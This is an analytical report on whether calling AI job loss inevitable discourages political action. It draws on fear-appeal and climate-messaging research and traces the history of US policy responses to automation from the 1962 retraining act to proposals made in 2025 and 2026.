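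Critics also suspect the motives of people who call automation inevitable. The Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago argues that the company needs scarce talent and has to persuade recruits that their choice makes no difference. If Mechanize's goal were really inevitable, he adds, nobody would need to work for it. But Barnett and his colleagues claim only that recruits can hasten automation that would otherwise happen later. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to check the evidence, especially when a seller of AI describes customers' job cuts as unavoidable.

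The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* goes further, blaming slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining position and arguing that people too often invoke technology as a distraction. Even if this is right about the past, it may not hold for AI, which could weaken workers' bargaining position by itself if employers no longer need them.

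### What senators said about a pause

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines whether a belief in inevitability affects lawmakers. It starts with a dispute described by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California had developed a tomato-harvesting machine that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people saw the critics as opponents of progress, although they were objecting to a decision about public spending.

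Leach then analysed the transcripts of six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, covering 15 hours of testimony, for recurring ideas. She found that industry witnesses often presented AI as unstoppable and that senators took up the idea. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI, even though several experts had asked for a pause.

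This evidence is suggestive but thin. Leach doesn't count how often the idea came up, and her conclusion about senators rests mainly on those two remarks. Her industry example of the genie metaphor comes from an Nvidia executive at the third hearing, but Booker had already used the metaphor at the first, so he can't have picked it up from that testimony.

Blumenthal's remark was also a prediction about politics, and so far he has been right. He then compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, which is an argument for more rules. Two months later, he and Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing advanced AI. A belief in inevitability may have led him to dismiss a pause, but he still pursued regulation.

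Leach is more persuasive when pointing out a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would hold back innovation, which implies that regulation can hold AI back.

The hearings offer little direct evidence about job loss. None of the six focused on employment, and of the 21 witnesses Leach lists, 13 worked or had worked in the technology industry and none came from a union. Senators might have discussed brakes and steers differently if a dismissed call-centre worker had testified.

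### Fear and the offer of a response

A fear appeal, such as a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, warns people of a danger in order to change their behavior. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who feel threatened consider whether a response would work and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or distrusting the messenger.

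An experiment published by Howard Leventhal and colleagues in 1965 shows the importance of a workable response. Yale students read booklets that warned about tetanus and recommended vaccination. About 28% of those who also received a specific plan, including a campus map showing the health centre, got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who did not. Each group contained only a few dozen students, but the difference is very large, and the researchers measured actual vaccinations.

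Later reviews support the principle but not its most dramatic version. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with 27,372 people, most of them from health studies. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that people could do something, and 0.21 when they didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues were stricter, accepting only experiments that varied both the threat and the response and that measured behaviour. In the only six they found, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response.

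So a warning without a remedy may be about half as effective as one with a remedy, or may not change behaviour at all. There is less evidence that it does harm. Calling job loss inevitable goes further than leaving out the remedy, because it denies that any remedy could prevent the loss. None of these reviews tested that kind of message about jobs.

The comparison with health is also limited because a student who gets a tetanus injection protects himself, while a voter who writes to her senator about AI changes almost nothing alone. To believe in a political response, she has to think that the policy would work, that other people will also ask for it, and that the government will listen. A journalist can name a remedy in one sentence, but may need much more to make it believable.

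### Accepting what is certain

People sometimes come to like what they can't avoid. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons reported two small studies of how people react to restrictions on their freedom, such as lower speed limits. When a restriction was sure to come into effect, people viewed it more favourably than a control group did and valued the lost freedom less. When there was a small chance that it wouldn't, they viewed it less favourably than the control group and valued the freedom more.

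Applied to AI, this suggests that people told "AI will certainly take your job" would accept the loss, while people told "AI will probably take your job unless Congress acts" would resist it. An accountant who thought her job was doomed, for example, might decide that it had always been dull. Ladreit's experiment offers weak evidence of such acceptance. Participants who learned that machines had caused layoffs were more likely to think the company was justified, but they may simply have thought that buying machines was a sensible business decision.

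Accepting job loss as inevitable could reduce anger without helping anyone prepare. It could also make benefits for people who lose their jobs easier to pass, if voters stopped arguing about whether to ban the machines. Laurin and her colleagues didn't study compensation, so either result is possible.

The speed-limit findings probably apply only in part to job loss. People know who set a speed limit and when it starts, and it slows most drivers by only a few minutes, whereas losing a job can mean losing a home. In three field studies that Laurin published in 2018, people became more accepting of an expected change once it took effect. For example, San Francisco residents viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it began than just before. Job losses forecast for 2030 have not happened yet, so they may not feel certain enough to produce the same response.

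A forecast might also affect people by seeming authoritative. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran an experiment with two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would leave Box A. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined its contents.

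Most participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and the average guess in a later study was about 62%. Someone who treats her own choice as a clue to the prediction should leave the dollar only if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Many therefore seem to have given the prediction more weight than their own estimates justified. The effect weakened but persisted after the AI had been wrong five times in a row, with 31% still leaving the dollar.

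Naito and Shirado tested predictions about a person's own next choice, which are very different from forecasts about the economy. Their work makes it plausible that people adjust to a prediction instead of trying to prove it wrong. Employers could do the same. A law firm convinced that AI will soon replace junior lawyers may stop hiring them before the software can do their work, which would make the forecast look accurate.

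### What climate research adds

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether frightening messages mobilise people or make them give up. Climate change is partly comparable to AI job loss, since both threaten people unequally, unfold over years and require laws that no individual can pass.

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published the biggest test of climate messaging in 2024, comparing eleven messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12%, more than any other. But none of the eleven increased the effort people put into a tedious online task that paid for real trees, and the negative message was among those that reduced it. A frightening video about AI may likewise spread quickly without leading its viewers to do anything difficult.

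That experiment tested gloom, which differs from fatalism, the belief that neither individual nor collective action can change an outcome. In surveys of Americans published in 2019, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished people who doubted that humans would do enough about climate change from those who doubted that humans could do anything about it. The first group tended to support climate policies more and to be more willing to act politically, while the fatalists tended to be less supportive and less willing to act. These are correlations, and people who dislike climate policy may find it convenient to believe that nothing works, but the surveys suggest that a writer can be pessimistic about what Congress will do without encouraging fatalism.

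Hopeful messages can also make people less concerned about a risk. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that good news about progress on carbon emissions was less effective than bad news at motivating people to cut them, partly because it made the risk seem smaller. A reassuring article about AI and jobs might likewise make readers feel less helpless but also less concerned.

Research on climate messaging applies imperfectly to AI job loss because climate campaigners agree on a goal, cutting emissions, and most people have had years to choose a side. Campaigners on AI job loss disagree about whether to slow AI, share its profits or retrain workers, so a voter may feel helpless simply because nobody has told her what to ask for.

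Research on earthquake reporting suggests a simple way for journalists to avoid making job loss seem inevitable. John McClure and colleagues in New Zealand showed people different news reports of earthquake damage. Readers of reports about widespread destruction tended to blame the earthquake. When the report described why some buildings had fallen while others stood, readers were more likely to blame poor design and to think the damage was preventable. Similarly, a reporter covering 300 layoffs at a call centre could look for a company that bought the same software but kept its staff and, if there is one, explain why the outcomes differed.

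The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies public communication, has tested ways to make people see AI as something humans control. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. In interviews and focus groups with a total of 136 people, those who had described AI as an outside force taking over society began to talk about it as a technology that humans control. FrameWorks also surveyed 7,867 adults, and some questions measured whether they thought society or the government could reduce bias in AI.

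That work was about bias, and its recommended definition could mislead people about jobs, because software doesn't have to be conscious to do a paralegal's work. A reader reassured that AI only finds patterns might feel more in control and prepare less. It would be safer to describe who decides to buy the software, who can regulate it and who keeps the savings.

### An experiment that could settle the question

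No published experiment seems to have varied whether AI job loss is described as inevitable while keeping the size of the loss the same. Menon and Zhang varied the date, and the experiments on political participation varied whether AI would destroy or create jobs, or what a politician promised to do. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a Cornell University study registered in June 2026, has the closest design. Its 1,500 planned participants would watch a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. The study would also record whether people opted in to training, but it doesn't vary whether the outcome is described as controllable. Its registration lists no results.

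A better test would cross the scale of the loss with how much control people have over it. Everyone except a control group would read that AI is expected to eliminate either 2 million or 20 million American jobs by 2035 under current policies. Each text would then end in one of three ways:

| Version | What readers learn about control |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The jobs will go, and AI's owners will keep the gains, whatever governments do |
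| Shareable | The jobs will go whatever governments do, but laws will decide who gets the gains |
| Open | Laws will affect both how many jobs go and who gets the gains |

The control group would read a text of the same length on an unrelated subject. Researchers would need to ask everyone how many jobs they expected to disappear, because readers of the version that leaves the outcome open might expect fewer losses, and that alone could change their other answers.

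Right after reading the text, participants could write a message for the researchers to deliver to their member of Congress, or donate part of a cash bonus to a group campaigning on AI and work. Offering these actions on the next screen would avoid the problem in the petition experiment, where the link came last and few people signed. The researchers would also measure political efficacy and support for slowing AI and for compensating workers, then contact everyone again a month later.

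If 10% of people who read the open version wrote to Congress and 8% of those who read the fixed version did, a study would need about 3,200 readers of each version to detect the gap with 80% power. With a control group of the same size, it would need 12,800 people, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Testing whether inevitability matters more when the loss is larger would take about 42,000 people if that difference were also two points.

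If readers of the fixed version wrote less often than the control group, calling job loss inevitable would discourage action. If they wrote more often than the control group but less often than readers of the open version, the claim would encourage action, though less than an honest account of the choices would. The shareable version matters most to someone like Amodei, who expects large job losses and wants the gains shared. If its readers wrote as often as readers of the open version, he could call the losses certain without discouraging action, as long as he also said that voters can decide who pays for them.

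## How alarm about automation has turned into policy

The United States has been through two waves of alarm about automation. The first, in the early 1960s, led to a national retraining programme, while the second, in the 2010s, led to a much-discussed proposal for a basic income but no national law. Public worry alone can't explain the difference, because people in both periods heard that machines were about to replace most workers.

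### Policy windows

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory of why governments take up some problems and ignore others that seem just as serious. The theory describes three "streams" that develop mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three meet, and a proposal that is ready then has a good chance of reaching the government's agenda.

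Suppose a state has a detailed plan to extend unemployment benefits, but it stalls for years because the governor opposes it and few people are out of work. Then a new governor takes office, and a month later a large insurer replaces 4,000 clerks with software. The plan may now pass within weeks, but if nobody had written it, legislators might have held hearings until the public lost interest.

Getting an issue on the agenda doesn't guarantee a law. Cairney and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple streams analysis* (2013) that attention can shift dramatically while policy stays the same, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve the problem. Signé describes later work that divides the process into two windows. In the first, an issue reaches the agenda. In the second, party numbers and veto powers help decide whether a proposal becomes law.

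Researchers in this tradition also distinguish problem brokers, who persuade others that a problem exists, from policy entrepreneurs, who promote a solution. Grey is a clear example of a problem broker because in his video he asks people to start thinking about mass unemployability but offers no remedy.

Some evidence suggests that public concern about AI can affect the first window. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced congressional attention, but only when people discussed the economic side of AI and not when they discussed its ethics. Talk of AI and jobs may therefore be more likely to reach Congress than most talk about AI, though the study measured attention and not laws.

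### The automation scare of the early 1960s

In February 1961 *Time* magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless". Unemployment rose from 4.8% in February 1960 to 7.1% in May 1961. That month President Kennedy told Congress that mass joblessness in prosperous times "would be intolerable", and within a week he sent it a bill to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to automation and other changes in industry. The bill became the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962.

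*MDTA*, Kremen's history for the Labor Department, recounts that unemployment failed to return to its earlier level after two recessions in the 1950s, and that congressional committees held hearings on automation in 1955 and 1960. Walter Buckingham, a management professor, told one of the committees that the displaced worker is rarely fired: "He is the one who is not hired." The Stanford payroll study found much the same pattern among young workers in 2026.

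A solution also already existed in Pennsylvania, which had been retraining unemployed people since 1952. In 1958 alone, 28,000 took part. Late in 1959 William Cooper, who supervised trade education in the state, suggested to one of its senators, Joseph Clark, that the federal government copy the scheme, and then drafted the bill himself. A Senate committee recommended a national training programme in March 1960, almost a year before the *Time* article, so the article can't have been the source of the idea. Press alarm may still have made the bill easier to pass.

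Politics had been the obstacle to retraining. President Eisenhower twice vetoed bills to help depressed areas because he thought they spent too much and took over local responsibilities. Earlier versions of those bills had included retraining. Kennedy campaigned against the vetoes in West Virginia and won the 1960 election. Retraining also appealed to both parties, since liberals saw it as a way to rescue unemployed people and conservatives as a way to get them off benefits. The retraining bill passed the Senate by 60 votes to 31 and the House by 354 to 62, and Kennedy signed it on 15 March 1962.

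The political opportunity was too limited for a larger programme. Labour secretary Arthur Goldberg wanted to combine training with new public jobs, but the White House told him he could have a training law or no law, according to *MDTA and CETA* (Ginzberg, 1996), a memoir by the economist who chaired the act's advisory committee. The vocational teachers' association submitted 34 amendments to the bill, and a Senate committee accepted 20, which kept most of the training under the control of state education boards. Unions cared more about stimulating the economy than about retraining.

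The act offered eligible workers up to 52 weeks of training, according to the Richmond Fed. The average trainee got 22 weeks, which Ginzberg thought was much too short to make people competitive even for entry-level jobs. Officials had expected to retrain experienced workers displaced by machines, but within a year they found that many applicants had very little schooling. The programme gradually shifted towards poor and badly educated people. It may have helped some of them, but it was no longer mainly a response to automation.

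### The Triple Revolution and the national commission

The alarm continued after the act passed. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes an "automation panic" among the press and public in the mid-1960s. In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories, who included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the civil-rights organiser Bayard Rustin, warned of revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

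The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that automated machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, so jobs could no longer be the main way to distribute income. It called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" on vulnerable workers. It mainly proposed an adequate income for every person and family "as a matter of right". For the transition, it also proposed public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and government licensing to control the speed of automation.

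In the terms of the experiment proposed earlier, this was a shareable message, meaning that jobs will go but society can decide who gets the gains. It shows that people can call job loss inevitable and still campaign for a remedy, but not that such a message persuades others. A White House lawyer replied within about two weeks, promising "thoughtful consideration" and pointing to the president's war on poverty.

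He also mentioned that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technology. Johnson made that request in his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1964) on 9 March, before the committee sent its memorandum, so the memorandum can't have prompted it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later wrote that the government had appointed the commission to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

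The commission's 14 members included union leaders, company heads and the economist Robert Solow. It started work in January 1965 and published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It found that output per hour had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% between 1909 and 1947. This was a substantial increase, but the commission saw no evidence that technology would advance too fast for growing demand for goods and services to offset, provided the government adopted suitable policies. It blamed the high unemployment of previous years on slow economic growth, arguing that growth determined how many people were out of work and for how long, while technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs.

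If the commission was right, the 1962 act responded to a partly mistaken diagnosis. Retraining helps when employers have vacancies that unemployed people lack the skills to fill, but it doesn't create vacancies. The commission credited the tax cuts and other fiscal policies adopted from 1964 on with lowering unemployment.

The commission still proposed large reforms. It said the government should be an employer of last resort, offering useful public work to people who couldn't find jobs, and should guarantee a minimum family income. It also recommended 14 years of free public education and a national computer system to match workers with jobs. Its members disagreed openly. Those from unions wanted national economic planning, while one company head called even a permanent body to study national goals "the denial of the essence of a free society". Thomas Watson, who ran the computer maker IBM,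 dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

### What lapsed when unemployment fell

Unemployment was about 5% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission and 3.8% when it reported, according to the Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's chairman insisted that the issues were as urgent as before, but officials in Washington were already more concerned about inflation and the Vietnam War. The private sector added about nine million jobs in the next five years, though the Triple Revolution group had expected almost none.

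| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Federal retraining | Enacted in 1962, extended, and replaced by a broader programme in 1973 |
| Public jobs for people who can't find work | Not adopted in the 1960s boom; enacted on a limited scale in 1971 |
| Guaranteed family income | Passed the House in 1970 and 1971, then failed in the Senate |
| Licensing to control the speed of automation | No national law |

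Ginzberg's advisory committee discussed public jobs in 1965 but dropped the idea after concluding that the time wasn't right. President Nixon later vetoed a bill that included public jobs, saying he didn't want to revive the "leaf-raking" jobs of the 1930s. Then unemployment rose to about 6%, and he accepted a package with 200,000 public jobs, partly to employ soldiers returning from Vietnam. The idea had survived in the policy stream, but the politicians who eventually adopted it were no longer worried about automation.

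The guaranteed income had a similar history. Nixon proposed a version in 1969 to reform welfare, and Congress argued mostly about poverty and willingness to work. In both cases, alarm about automation helped bring an idea to national attention but was not enough to get it passed once jobs became easier to find.

### Basic income and Andrew Yang

The second wave began with forecasts instead of a recession. Unemployment was falling when Frey and Osborne published their 47% estimate in 2013, and it kept falling for most of the next six years. Supporters of a basic income used the forecasts to argue for it, although the idea was much older than the technology.

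A public discussion in Washington in October 2015 linked alarm about automation to a policy proposal, basic income. According to the transcript of Brookings' *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), the moderator introduced the 47% figure as the share of workers with a high probability of losing their jobs to automation within 20 years. Frey and Osborne had not made that forecast. The panel then moved to basic income. Scott Santens, a campaigner, suggested perhaps $1,000 a month, which would let people refuse badly paid work. The investor Nick Hanauer also found the idea intriguing but rejected the premise. He argued that robots couldn't take all the jobs because they don't buy anything, and that the economy's rules are choices people make.

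Andrew Yang, a businessman with no experience of elected office, entered the Democratic presidential primary in November 2017, warning that automation would wipe out millions of jobs, including those of truck drivers. He proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. For roughly 250 million adults, this would cost about $3 trillion a year before savings, or two-thirds of federal spending in 2019. Yang planned to recover part of the cost through a new sales tax and by making people choose between the payment and some existing benefits.

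Yang lasted longer in the race than several governors and senators, and millions of people heard about basic income from him. But he won no delegates and withdrew in February 2020 after receiving about 3% of the vote in New Hampshire. In Kingdon's terms, Yang had a solution and a forecast of a problem, but with unemployment at 3.5%, most voters were not yet experiencing it.

Six weeks later, Congress approved payments of $1,200 to most adults because of the pandemic. The theory that inspired Kingdon describes organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", and here a solution proposed for automation was used for the pandemic. Yang's campaign may have made cash payments more familiar, but Congress had also sent out tax rebates in 2001 and 2008. The pandemic payments were temporary, and lawmakers didn't present them as a response to automation.

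Yang's strategy assumed that people who feared automation would want a basic income. Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson examined this assumption in *They're Coming for You!*. In November 2019, while Yang was still campaigning, they recruited 3,600 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents rated from 1 to 4 how likely it was that robots or computers would replace their own job in their lifetime, and from 1 to 5 how strongly they supported a basic income. The researchers also assigned each occupation a risk level based on a 2017 analysis by the consultancy McKinsey.

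The expert ratings explained less than 1% of the differences in how threatened workers felt. Support for a basic income rose with this sense of threat, not with the ratings. The table shows the average support the researchers' model predicts.

| Respondent | Thinks own job is "not at all likely" to be automated | Thinks it is "very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, low-risk job | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Democrat, medium-risk job | 3.8 | 4.1 |
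| Republican, low-risk job | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Republican, medium-risk job | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Fear of automation made more difference among Republicans than among Democrats, but party usually mattered more than fear. Among people in low-risk jobs, Republicans who were sure a machine would replace them supported a basic income less than Democrats who weren't worried at all. The result for medium-risk Republicans is striking, but it probably rests on few people, since the analysis included only about 700 Republicans across all risk groups.

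The survey doesn't show that fear of losing a job leads people to support a guaranteed income. People who feel insecure in general may both expect to lose their jobs and want a guaranteed income, although the link remained when the researchers accounted for income and economic vulnerability. The question also didn't mention what the policy would cost. Mechanical Turk workers, who do insecure online work, aren't typical of the public.

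Even if the link is causal, it was of limited use to Yang because he was running in a Democratic primary, where most voters already liked the idea of a basic income and fear added little support. Fear might have persuaded Republicans, but Haglin and colleagues expected Republican leaders to oppose anything resembling a basic income. No Republican in Congress voted for the 2021 law that sent out another round of payments.

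### Laws and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Most measures adopted or proposed since 2025 are meant to count AI job losses or control how employers use AI. Few would help large numbers of people who lose their jobs.

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, and how many positions they had decided not to fill, because of AI. The second number matters more if Buckingham's remark still holds. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

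In March 2025, New York State added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to tick if automation contributed to the cuts. No employer ticked it in the first few months. Employers may have been telling the truth, but they have little reason to volunteer this information to a regulator. A reporting law needs a clear definition of an AI layoff and some way to check the answers.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
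|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, US Congress | Requires reports on AI layoffs and unfilled positions | Introduced in November 2025; lapses in January 2027 if not passed |
| New York layoff form | Asks whether automation contributed | In use since March 2025 |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill | Would have restricted firing or disciplining workers by software alone | Vetoed in October 2025 |
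| Illinois employment law | Bans discriminatory use of AI in hiring and firing, and requires notice to workers | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, workplace ban | Bans most AI that infers workers' emotions | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for hiring and management software | Requires human oversight and checks for risk | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
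| EU Platform Work Directive | Requires a human to decide on dismissing app-based workers such as couriers | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |

These laws would help a paralegal facing unfair dismissal by software, but would do much less for her if her firm lawfully decided it no longer needed paralegals. German workers have somewhat more say, because an employer must negotiate with the elected works council over compensation for large layoffs, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an expert when a company introduces AI. These rights build on labour law that existed long before the current alarm.

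Andy Hall, the Stanford political scientist who writes Free Systems, collected the AI bills proposed in American state legislatures over three years. In May 2026 he reported that most of the labour bills limited surveillance of workers or automated decisions about them. Democrats concentrated on those limits, while Republicans preferred to collect data and plan for changes in the workforce. Hall found no state or federal bill proposing the sweeping measures populists might demand in response to job losses on the scale AI executives were predicting. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

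The most ambitious plans have come from AI companies. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested taxes on computing power, public investment funds and an "Automation Adjustment Assistance" programme. The programme would copy Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal scheme that retrained and supported workers displaced by imports. Congress let that scheme's authorisation expire in 2022 and it stopped accepting new groups of workers, which makes it a discouraging model. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies. Alaska has a smaller fund of this kind, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

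Hall doubts that these plans can succeed. He argues that major American social reforms came from conflict, as the New Deal did when strikers and populist movements threatened something more radical. In his view, a settlement designed by the companies that caused the disruption would lack legitimacy, and people who had lost their jobs would demand more.

The 1962 act complicates the first argument. Congress passed it even though unemployed workers didn't march for retraining and even the unions were lukewarm. The act was cheap, threatened no one's profits, and gave vocational teachers a reason to lobby for it. The guaranteed income proposed in 1964 was expensive and did threaten profits, and Hall's argument applies better to reforms of that size.

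AI companies have a resource that the Triple Revolution group lacked. Signé cites research describing big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", which can draw attention to a problem, supply the solution and pay lobbyists to promote it. They can also favour solutions that suit them. Watson avoided suspicion of self-interest in 1966 by withdrawing from recommendations about his own product, but an AI company can't do the same when its product is the entire subject. A simple test of the companies' motives would be whether they lobby for the taxes in their papers when a legislature considers one.

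### How prepared officials feel

Mayors, county commissioners and state officials will run many of the job centres and training schemes that would fill up in a wave of layoffs. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The answers are now dated, since even the second survey took place only about half a year after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could do a programmer's daily work.

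At the time, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. More than half thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Yet 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their area by 2050, and only 17% expected an increase.

Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% in one year, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The increase suggests that a striking product like ChatGPT can change officials' views faster than years of forecasts had. But the study couldn't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, including the news coverage of ChatGPT.

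Their preferred remedies would have been familiar in 1962. Retraining had the support of 76%, while 58% rejected a basic income and 24% favoured it. Retraining is easy to agree on because it requires little from employers or taxpayers and is meant to lead to a job. The experience of the 1960s suggests checking how many weeks of training people will get, and whether employers will have vacancies afterwards, before relying on it. Vacancies will be harder to predict if AI becomes able to do the new job while workers are training for it.

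### Does a backlash need higher unemployment?

Hall distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash, which he defines as concrete demands for punitive policies, such as bans on using AI in particular industries. He predicts that a backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He bases this on recent estimates, which suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so two points could have reversed the result in 2024. Hall notes that these estimates come from ordinary recessions, when the whole economy shrinks. Voters might react differently if AI made the economy grow while they lost their jobs.

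History offers four rough tests:

| Period | Unemployment | Story blaming machines | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Up from 4.8% to 7.1%, then down | Yes | Retraining law |
| 2013–early 2020 | Down from about 7% to 3.5% | Yes, mostly as a forecast | Yang's campaign, no national law |
| Spring 2020 | Up from 3.5% to 14.8% | No, the pandemic | Temporary cash and higher benefits |
| November 2026 | 4% | Yes, but disputed | Bills on reporting and surveillance |

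The last three are consistent with Hall's prediction, because one of his two conditions was missing each time and no broad backlash against automation followed. The first fits his prediction less well. In 1961 unemployment had risen by more than two points, newspapers and politicians blamed automation, and Kennedy was already describing something like the jobless prosperity that Hall fears. Yet Congress responded with training courses, not restrictions on machines. The Triple Revolution group proposed licensing automation three years later, but as part of a plan to encourage it.

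One explanation is that a moderate remedy was ready when the political opportunity came. The economy also recovered before anger could build. If that is right, two points may be enough to force a response, while the available proposals and the length of the slump decide whether the response is punitive. This would support Hall's advice to develop good policies before a crisis more than it would support his numerical threshold.

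The midterm elections of November 2026 are a weak test. The Democrats won, but the president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, and AI wasn't among voters' top three issues. Unemployment had not risen by two points, so Hall's theory predicted no backlash at the polls, but so would a theory in which voters don't care much about AI.

Opposition to data centres is better evidence against him. In the spring of 2026, some candidates were already making the concrete and punitive demand that data centre construction be halted, though unemployment had not jumped. Hall, citing the writer Matthew Yglesias, suspects that much of this is ordinary opposition to large buildings nearby. A backlash against AI may therefore start from grievances unrelated to employment, such as noise and electricity bills.

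Hall also proposes laws that take effect automatically, such as one that makes AI companies share profits once unemployment passes a set level. Legislators could use a quiet period to prepare for a crisis this way, without having to act during the next policy window. The United States has had a modest version since 1970, when Congress created extra weeks of unemployment benefits that start automatically in states where unemployment is high and rising. The main trigger is based on the number of people claiming benefits. Graduates who have never been hired can't claim them, so a state could lose thousands of entry-level jobs without activating that trigger.
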